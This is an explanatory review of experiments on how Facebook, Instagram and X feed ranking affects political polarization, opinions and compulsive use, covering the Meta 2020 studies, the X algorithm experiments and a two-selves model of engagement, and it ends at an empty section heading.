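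A fourth paper from 2023, *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook*, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, was descriptive. It used aggregated data on all adult American users to compare the political news they could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with. Many links had mainly conservative or mainly liberal audiences, and far more had almost exclusively conservative audiences than almost exclusively liberal ones. Links posted by Pages and in groups had more segregated audiences than links posted by individual users. Of the links that users had posted at least 100 times and Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers.

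*Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* objects that ranking appears to increase this segregation when researchers group news by website, but makes no difference when they analyze each link separately. Grouping by website can hide very one-sided audiences. Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals watch one YouTube video, and 10 conservatives and 90 liberals watch another. Each video has a segregated audience, but YouTube as a whole appears perfectly mixed. The analysis of individual links is therefore more convincing. The paper also notes that in the chronological-feed experiment, ranking reduced exposure to political posts from like-minded sources. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook's algorithm created the echo chambers, though the algorithm could still have affected what people read inside them.

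### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The project also included the largest deactivation experiment so far, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effect of about five weeks' absence.

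In those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the paid group still used the platform on a given day, compared with roughly 90% of the control group, so the payment reduced daily use by about 83%. To estimate the effect of leaving completely, Allcott and colleagues in effect divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. If the groups differed by 0.025 SD, for example, the estimate would be 0.025 ÷ 0.83 = 0.03 SD.

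Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 SD for Facebook (interval −0.062 to almost exactly zero) and 0.030 SD for Instagram (interval −0.064 to 0.003). The Facebook result would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and sixteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average even if nothing had an effect. After they corrected for this, neither result was significant. Still, two nearly equal estimates in the same direction are compatible with a small polarizing effect as well as with none. For polarization on political issues, the researchers could rule out effects of more than 0.04 SD in either direction.

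Other outcomes changed more. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of recent news. They seemed better at recognizing misinformation, by 0.042 SD, but this was not significant after correction. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change significantly. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this result narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold. A large effect on votes would also be surprising, because participants' opinion of Trump hardly changed.

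These results concern the whole product, not its ranking, and they depend on what people do instead of using it. People who left Facebook shifted about a quarter of the time they freed up to Instagram, other social apps and news apps, and the researchers could not observe how they spent the rest. The participants were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million people Facebook invited, 52,821 consented and were willing to leave for the payment. Weighting can correct for differences in characteristics such as race, education and party, but not for everything that makes someone willing to quit for $150.

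Experiments have repeatedly found that deactivation reduces news knowledge. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports the same effect in a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. The emotional effects of deactivation are part of the evidence on Instagram and compulsive use.

### The dispute over the 2018 experiment

Before the 2020 project, the best-known evidence that Facebook polarizes people came from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. They paid a random subset of 2,897 participants to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. Later papers often cite this result as proof that Facebook polarizes people.

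The index combined seven measures, and the largest effect was on one that few people would call polarization. That measure compared how often participants said they had seen news in the past four weeks that helped them understand their own party's point of view with how often they said so for the other party. People who had just left Facebook would naturally see less news from their own side, whether or not their opinions had changed. Without this measure, the effect is about half as large and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). The original paper states that the result is robust to leaving out any one of the seven measures, which is defensible as a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its statistical significance.

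In their 2024 paper, Allcott and colleagues also returned to the 2018 data. Leaving Facebook had reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 SD, which was significant, and affective polarization by 0.06 SD, which was not. The 2020 experiment's confidence interval for issue polarization excludes a 0.10 SD reduction, so the two experiments conflict on issues but not on affective polarization. The researchers suggest that leaving Facebook makes less difference during a presidential election because people hear about politics everywhere. They also note that the two surveys asked about different issues. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

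### What the null results exclude

When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Tech Policy Press quotes and criticizes this statement in *The Politics of Social Media Research*. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta also stressed that the outside researchers were fully independent. The word "alone" makes Clegg's statement easy to defend, since hardly anyone claims that Facebook is the only cause. But he also claimed that the studies added to evidence against "meaningful effects" on political attitudes. Whether they did depends on how large an effect must be to matter.

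Columbia Journalism Review reported that several of the academics, as well as Michael Wagner and officials at *Science*, objected that Meta had overstated or mischaracterized some findings. *Science* had headlined its coverage "Wired to Split". Meta reportedly asked for a question mark at the end, and the journal refused. Meta had a point about the headline, because the three feed experiments had not found that the platforms' design divided people, though they had not shown that it didn't.

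In each of the three feed experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 SD on either side. These intervals exclude an average effect of more than about 0.06 SD from these changes over this period. The researchers took their first post-election measurements about six weeks into the experiment.

Levi Boxell and colleagues (2022) found that affective polarization in the United States, the gap between feelings towards the two parties, grew from about 25 to 50 points on a 100-point scale between 1978 and 2020, a rise of about 1.1 SD. One SD was therefore about 23 points, so an effect of 0.03 SD is about 0.7 of a point, which is too small to notice in a friend.

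Whether the effect is small relative to the historical trend depends on how many years of the trend it is compared with. Allcott and colleagues give the average rise as 0.021 SD a year. If their estimate for Facebook were exactly right, five weeks without the platform would undo about a year and a half of that rise, though the interval extends from almost nothing to about three years. They describe the effects as small relative to the long-term trend. That is true of the whole trend since 1978, but a five-week break should not be expected to reverse four decades of political change.

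### Why the total effect could be larger

The experiments measured the effect of slightly changing individual users' feeds for a short time. The claim that social media polarized America is about the effect of giving feeds to almost everyone for more than a decade. That effect could be much larger, for several reasons.

The changes were modest. Removing reshares cut political content by less than a fifth, and a chronological feed increased it. Participants could still use the rest of Facebook and other platforms such as YouTube and X. The changes also happened at an unusual time, when the election dominated conversation and Facebook had already taken steps to reduce partisan content. And the people most susceptible to a polarizing feed may have been less likely to volunteer for a study, or too few to affect an average.

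Duration could matter even more, depending on how quickly the effects of a feed fade. Suppose each week of exposure adds an amount *a* to a person's polarization, and a fraction *f* of what has accumulated fades every week. The total after *n* weeks is

a × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) ÷ f

If 10% fades each week, the total is 4.7*a* after six weeks and levels off at 10*a*, about twice the six-week total. If only 1% fades each week, the total is 5.9*a* after six weeks and levels off at 100*a*, 17 times the six-week total. A six-week experiment can hardly distinguish between these cases. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of political information are often small and temporary, which suggests faster fading. But that evidence comes mostly from single messages such as campaign ads, and a feed that repeats similar messages every day for years may work differently.

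The experiments also could not detect network-wide effects. In simplified form:

polarization of a person = baseline + A × (own feed changed: 1 or 0) + B × (share of all users whose feeds changed)

An experiment on individual users measures only how changing a person's own feed affects that person. If Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, each person would also be affected by the changes to other people's feeds. This additional effect had almost no influence on the result of the study of like-minded sources, because the study changed the feeds of about one in 20,000 American Facebook users.

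B could arise if the 2018 ranking pushed parties towards negative posts, as European parties complained, since only a change to most people's feeds would remove that pressure. Participants' friends also kept their old feeds and could pass on the anger in conversation. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge such "general equilibrium" effects and write that removing Facebook altogether could affect how people get information and what news outlets cover.

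Switching everybody to a chronological feed could also make feeds worse, because publishers would gain by posting as often as possible and might fill them with low-effort political content. The objection therefore shows that the experiments don't settle the total effect of engagement ranking, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmful.

Given these differences, a reasonable guess is that the total effect is 10 or 20 times as large as the measured one, although no one can calculate the multiplier precisely. If the true effect in the experiments was 0.03 SD, the total would be between 0.3 and 0.6 SD. If it was 0.06 SD, close to the upper end of the intervals, 20 times as much would be 1.2 SD, more than the entire rise since 1978. If it was zero, multiplying it would still give zero, leaving only the network-wide effects. The feed experiments are therefore compatible with social media having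 caused anywhere from none to all of the growth in affective polarization.

In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger is more pessimistic. He regards the project as the high point of this kind of research, but argues that precise estimates from a few months of 2020 have unclear relevance to platforms that change too quickly for anyone to repeat the study. He wants regulators to make companies measure and disclose the effects of their own products. The emergency measures support his point about change. But an experiment can still refute a claim about the period it covers, and before 2023 many people would have predicted that a chronological or less one-sided feed would make users noticeably less polarized within a few months.

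### Was social media the main cause of polarization?

Other kinds of evidence are more informative about the total effect, and they suggest that social media was probably not the main cause of polarization in the United States.

Social media can explain at most part of the rise in affective polarization, which began more than two decades before Facebook was founded in 2004. If the rise was steady, about 60% of it came before then, leaving only about 0.4 SD for social media to explain. An effect at the top of the range that the experiments allow could account for that remainder, but so could whatever caused the earlier rise, if it continued.

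Boxell and colleagues also found, in a 2017 study, that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. This is hard to explain if feeds polarize the people who read them. It is weaker evidence against network-wide effects, because someone who has never used Facebook can watch a television program about what politicians post there. The data also end in 2012, before several of the ranking changes that critics blame most.

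Americans get much of their partisan news outside social media, which accounts for perhaps a quarter of their exposure to political news. Cable television and talk radio also reach tens of millions of people. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that cable news channels could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the one between 2000 and 2008, an increase they described as fairly small in absolute terms. A medium's share of exposure may differ from its share of the effect, because a minute on a feed that rewards outrage may polarize people more or less than a minute of talk radio.

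Affective polarization rose in some of the roughly dozen countries that Boxell and colleagues (2022) compared and fell in others, although people in all of them adopted social media. Facebook used the same comparison to defend itself. The comparison is good evidence that social media does not polarize every society to the same degree, but a feed might still worsen divisions in a country with two hostile parties while having little effect in one where five parties share power.

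For a better test, Meta could randomly choose whole cities or states, alter the ranking for nearly everyone there for a year or more, and compare them with the rest. Some effects would still spread through national politics and media, but the comparison would include changes in how neighbours, local newspapers and local politicians behave. The project's papers since its deactivation study examine other questions, such as how misinformation spreads on Facebook and the effects of political ads. All of its feed experiments began with people whose feeds Facebook already ranked, so they tested the effect of switching the ranking off or altering it. An experiment on X has since tested the effect of switching it on.

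## X: who is amplified and whether it changes opinions

X, called Twitter until July 2023, lets users choose between a ranked feed and one limited to accounts they follow. In 2023 the followed-accounts feed was chronological, so researchers could compare the two without the company's permission. Four studies, with data from 2020 to 2024, examine which political posts the ranking amplifies and how those posts affect readers.

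### Twitter's own control group

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of its users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a random sample of those who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter. The two groups had 11.6 million and 46.5 million users respectively, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

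The researchers measured how much ranking increased the reach of a set of posts:

amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw any of the posts ÷ share of the chronological group who did) − 1

At 0%, people in both groups are equally likely to see the posts. At 100%, people with the ranked feed are twice as likely to see them. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

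Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to posts from 3,634 accounts of members of parliament in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The difference was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that Twitter's ranking favored extreme parties.

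The right's advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 100 people in the chronological group and 200 in an equally large ranked group, an amplification of 100%. If both reach the same people in each group, the party's amplification is also 100%. If they reach the same 100 people in the chronological group but two separate sets of 200 in the ranked group, the party's reach grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. The ranking may therefore have spread right-wing parties' posts to a wider public without favoring the typical right-wing politician.

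The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people in the chronological group also saw posts that users with the ranked feed had found and shared. It also doesn't show why the right gained more. Twitter stressed that what people see depends on how they use the system as well as on its design. Right-wing parties may, for example, have written posts that drew more replies. The study also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

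### What readers thought of the posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users to judge the posts. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension the users installed collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

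The posts from the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. They expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD for all posts and 0.75 SD for political ones. After reading a post from the ranked feed, users reported feeling worse about the opposing side, by 0.17 SD. These figures are not comparable with those from the Facebook experiments, because one SD here measures variation among posts rather than people. Users also reported their feelings just after reading a single post, and those feelings may not last.

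Users said they valued the posts in the ranked feed slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but valued its political posts less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. This is good evidence that, for political posts, ranking for engagement departs from what users want, at least if users are the best judges of what they want to read. For other posts, the study found a small advantage for the ranked feed.

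Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed, made up of the ten posts each person most wanted to see out of their twenty or so. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed. But almost all the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. With so few posts to choose from, the simulation could not show whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

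### Moving hostile posts up and down

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether the hostile posts that X's ranking may promote make their readers more hostile. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. Without X's involvement, they wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's ranked feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and displayed it in a new order about three seconds later.

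The model checked posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A political post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left the feed unchanged for the first three. It then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised the total by 23%. Altogether, 1,256 people completed the study.

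Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (interval −4.79 to −0.17). Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years of the historical rise in polarization, although nobody knows whether a shift produced in a week would last. Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but these effects were no longer detectable in the final survey.

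Both results on warmth only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% decrease, though the confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects may be quite different in size. The participants used X in a desktop browser and already saw a good deal of politics. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo points out that the effect on voting is unknown, in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert comments, *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*.

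Gayo Avello believes the result challenges the Meta experiments, in which a chronological feed left polarization unchanged. But Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility and more politics, while the extension removed almost nothing but hostile posts. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University, another of the experts, considers the two results compatible for this reason. The extension experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but not whether X's ranking leaves people more polarized than a chronological feed would.

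The study also bears on whether X profits from hostility. Reducing hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on how often people used X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't fully support this. The reshare rate was 0.46% with fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group, and the rate of likes was 4.15% compared with 4.96%. Differences that large would matter a great deal to a company if they were real, but the study was too small to establish whether they were. Hostile posts did not, however, attract more engagement than other political posts.

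### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the largest independent experiment on X's ranking. Unlike the Meta experiments, this one also switched the ranking on for people who had been using a chronological feed.

The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023 and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Chance then decided which feed each person should use for the next seven weeks or so, and 4,965 people completed a second survey at the end. This produced four groups:

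| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to the chronological feed | Assigned to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 (no change) | 580 (ranking switched on) |
| Ranked | 1,841 (ranking switched off) | 1,918 (no change) |

Gauthier and colleagues compared people only within a row, using the first row to estimate the effect of switching the ranking on and the second to estimate the effect of switching it off. The next table gives both effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative answers.

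| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (P = 0.014) | −0.06 (P = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (P = 0.016) | +0.04 (P = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (P = 0.026) | 0.00 (P = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (P = 0.007) | +0.01 (P = 0.773) |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (P = 0.004) | +0.02 (P = 0.453) |
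| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (P = 0.824) | 0.00 (P = 0.883) |

X's ranked feed increased engagement, which supports fidelity, as it did on Facebook. The opinions of people who switched to the ranked feed also moved to the right. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations on the overall index would move a person from the 50th percentile of conservatism to about the 55th. The people who switched did not become more attached to the Republican Party or more hostile to the opposing party.

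Switching off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes among people who had been using it. Two effects can be similar in size even if only one is statistically significant, so the difference has to be tested directly. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. For the overall index they add up to 0.141 SD, and the published figures imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.049. That puts the sum 2.9 standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. For engagement, the sum is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the two effects may be equal and opposite.

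The experiment detected no effect on affective polarization, even though Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked feed and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people colder towards their opponents. The difference in hostility between X's two feeds may have an effect too small for this experiment to detect. Piccardi's extension targeted hostile posts specifically, and warmth still shifted by only about two degrees in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that partisanship and affective polarization change more slowly than opinions on current issues.

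### What the ranked feed showed

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, and a language model classified the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues put the increase in the ranked feed at 2.9 percentage points, or about 20%. The share of liberal posts was one point, or 3%, higher in the ranked feed.

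Liberal posts made up 33% of the ranked feed on X in 2023, almost twice the share of conservative posts, partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The ranking made each person's feed somewhat more conservative than the accounts they had chosen to follow. News reports often gave only the relative increase of 20%, which can make the feed sound conservative overall.

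The change in who wrote the posts was larger. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, said in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that he found it shocking that simplistic statements by activists were replacing good journalism. The study did not test participants' political knowledge, so it does not show whether they knew less as a result.

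### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows posts by strangers, some of whom users then follow. People who switched to the ranked feed ended up following a larger number of conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD), especially conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), but not significantly more liberal accounts. A chronological feed still shows posts from the newly followed accounts, so part of the ranking's influence remains after the ranking is turned off.

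In an example with invented numbers, a person follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 10 of them conservative. During seven weeks on the ranked feed, the person follows five more conservative accounts. If the person returns to the chronological feed, 15 of every 105 posts are conservative, or about 14% instead of 10%. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has already added accounts this way, so switching off the ranking removes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow but leaves the added accounts in place.

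The researchers checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

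This could explain why the Meta experiments found no political effect of a chronological feed. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the ranking may already have influenced which Pages and groups they followed. This may also explain why leaving Facebook altogether has sometimes had political effects, since people who leave no longer see posts from the accounts they followed.

The explanation has limits. The Meta studies mostly measured polarization, which did not change on X even when the ranking was switched on, so the two sets of results agree where they measured the same thing. The asymmetry concerns opinions on policies and current events. A Facebook feed also depends heavily on friends, whom people mostly know already, so ranking may have less influence on whom users connect with there than on X. Nobody has published an experiment that switches the ranking on for Facebook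 users who had been using the site without it.

No one has directly observed opinions persisting after the ranking is switched off. Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), claims that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", but no group in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence from two separate groups, one that gained the ranked feed and one that lost it. A follow-up that returned the 580 people to their old feed and surveyed them some months later would have tested the claim.

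### How much weight the result can bear

The estimated effect of switching the algorithmic feed on comes from 1,206 people who had rejected that feed, X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to correct for these differences did not change the results, but it could not correct for traits the survey did not measure. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they read and may react differently when they lose that control. In that case, the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off would reflect differences between the two groups rather than the direction of the switch. The evidence on which accounts people followed is more limited still, because only 556 of the 1,206 shared their account names.

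Compliance is a smaller problem. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and completing the second survey, and 85% reported keeping to it always or most of the time. Among those who agreed to install the browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed. If some participants used the other feed, the two groups became more alike, which would usually make the measured effect too small.

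The evidence for each separate topic is modest. If the usual significance threshold of 0.05 is divided by three to allow for tests on three topics, the results on policy priorities and Ukraine remain significant, but the result on Trump does not. The overall index, which the researchers built to deal with the problem of multiple tests, has a P value of 0.004 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. This is good evidence of some shift to the right, but the shift could be barely noticeable or five times as large. It seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

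Four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the study's design but warned against generalizing from its results. The study covered active users in one country during one summer, and X has kept changing its system since. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over longer periods. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo concluded that the study demonstrates a gradual influence on particular attitudes, not "massive manipulation".

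This influence is not necessarily harmful. A person who gives more priority to immigration after seven weeks on X may have been misled, or may have encountered arguments that their usual sources left out. The experiment found no significant effect on life satisfaction. The result is more troubling as evidence of power, because a setting that most users never change can shift the opinions of a large population without their agreement and perhaps without their knowledge.

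### Engagement or the owner's politics

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and publicly endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, so another possible explanation for the conservative slant is that the system serves its owner's political aims as well as his revenue.

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds in the summer of 2023, not the same feed before and after Musk took over, so their experiment didn't test the effect of his changes to the platform. Social Media Today's *Research Shows That X Amplifies Conservative Political Views* describes it as if it did. Gauthier and colleagues note only that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. Huszár's results show that the ranking already favored mainstream right-wing parties in 2020, under different owners. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether the slant has grown.

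Quattrociocchi regards the shift in opinion as a by-product of ranking for engagement. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative. Consistent with this, posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of 715 American users found that X promotes posts that make users angry, that replies in particular increase the visibility of such posts, and that the effect is stronger for Democrats.

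Together these findings suggest how conservative posts could reach Democrats without any political intention. A Democrat replies angrily to a conservative post, and the system counts the reply as engagement and shows the user more such posts. In Gauthier's data, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. The share rose proportionally much less for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%.

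The evidence for deliberate changes after 2022 is mostly indirect. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes an analysis by its author and his colleague Mark Andrejevic of engagement with prominent political accounts in 2024. After 13 July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility relative to progressive ones.

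A change in the ranking would explain the timing, but so would the news that day, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Musk endorsed Trump for president. The published percentages also imply that likes per view rose by about 20% (2.86 ÷ 2.38) and reposts per view by about 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38). If X had only shown Musk's posts to more people, these rates would probably have fallen, because the additional viewers would probably have been less interested than his usual audience. The increase suggests that public interest in him also grew, but it does not rule out a boost, particularly one aimed at users likely to agree with him.

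Other evidence has similar gaps. Theo Serlin of King's College London told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who used Twitter before Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to people who did not. His research does not separate the algorithm's effect from that of Musk's changes to content moderation or his own frequent posting. Social Media Today mentions reports that X specifically boosts Musk's posts. If the reports are accurate, this boost would be the clearest sign of an owner's preference, though favoring one man's account is not the same as favoring a party. The same article lists audits by Sky News and two American newspapers that found a slant to the right, which both explanations predict.

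X's published code is limited evidence of how its feed works, because a company can run different code from what it publishes. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* notes that the public record of code changes suggests X has not altered its recommendation system much since 2023, and describes this as implausible. X's August 2026 release also describes the system as it was then, not as it was during the 2024 election.

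### What would tell the two apart

The difference between the explanations can be expressed in a simplified formula:

final score = engagement score × m

Under pure engagement ranking, m does not depend on a post's politics. An owner with a political preference would set it above 1 for posts he likes, or below 1 for posts he dislikes. Suppose a liberal post has an engagement score of 0.50 and a conservative one has 0.46. With m = 1 for both, the liberal post ranks first. If the owner sets m to 1.1 for conservative posts, the conservative post scores 0.506 and ranks first instead. The company loses a little engagement each time this happens.

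Researchers with access to X's logs could look for such a multiplier by comparing liberal and conservative posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts consistently ranked higher, and ordinary factors such as post age did not explain the difference, engagement could not be the reason. They could also check whether reach changed suddenly while users' reactions to the same kinds of posts did not. An experiment could remove the suspected boost for some users. If those users used X more as a result, the owner had been giving up engagement for influence.

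Comparing countries would help outsiders without such access distinguish engagement ranking from an owner's preference. Quattrociocchi expects engagement ranking to favor different political camps in different places, depending on what people there write and share. A feed that follows its owner's preference should favor the same camp even where that camp's posts are less engaging. Internal instructions would be the most direct evidence, as they were for Facebook's ranking.

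Whether X's slant comes from ranking for engagement or from its owner's politics affects what kind of precedent it is, though the system serves its operator in both cases. If engagement explains the slant, X may be an example of a market distortion, and better metrics would help. If the owner gives up engagement to spread his views, profit-seeking is not the cause, and pressure from investors and advertisers might even restrain him. Better metrics would not help in that case, because an owner who wants political influence has no reason to adopt them. The two explanations can overlap, since political influence may bring a company contracts or favorable regulation. An owner may also not need to change anything if a system built for engagement already promotes the politics he prefers.

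## Instagram, teenagers and compulsive use

The experiments on Facebook and X mostly measured political opinions. The main complaint about Instagram is that its users, especially teenage girls, spend more time on the app than they want to and feel worse as a result. A defender can answer that teenagers open Instagram many times a day by choice. The strength of that answer depends on how well people's behaviour reveals what is good for them.

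### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one whose preferences they treat as the user's real ones. The platform sees only what the user does. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

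In the model, the user views items one after another. Each is worth v on average to the reflective self, which could have spent the time on something else worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can leave only when the impulsive self loses interest. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self to go straight on to the next. A session therefore starts with items the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and continues with p/(1 − p) items the user does not want:

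items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows its own weakness, so it does not open the app if it expects the net benefit to be negative. The table uses invented values (W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9) and varies only p, the pull on the impulsive self.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Unwanted items | Net benefit to the user |
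|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none (the user stays away) | none | 0 |

As the pull increases, sessions get longer and the user benefits less from them. The platform could also have reached 14 items by offering posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. The user would then have wanted all 14, and the net benefit would have been 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that measures session length cannot distinguish these two feeds.

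Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when posts differ only in their pull, the feed that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. If the pull grows any stronger, the user quits. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A stronger pull can still benefit the user if more tempting posts are also more enjoyable. If v in the example rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with 11 items and a benefit of 6. Engagement peaks at nearly 19 items, where the benefit is again zero.

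The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, and it fails because it assumes that their behaviour reveals their preferences. A bad proxy can therefore be enough to create a gap between engagement and welfare, although a company that sells advertising has less reason to close it.

In the model, regret also doesn't show that users would be better off without the app. On average they are never worse off with it, because if they were, their reflective self would stay away. They lose only in comparison with a better feed. For the app to make them worse off than having no app, they must either underestimate its pull or have lost something better to do. Economists have tested for both.

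### Paying people to put down their phones

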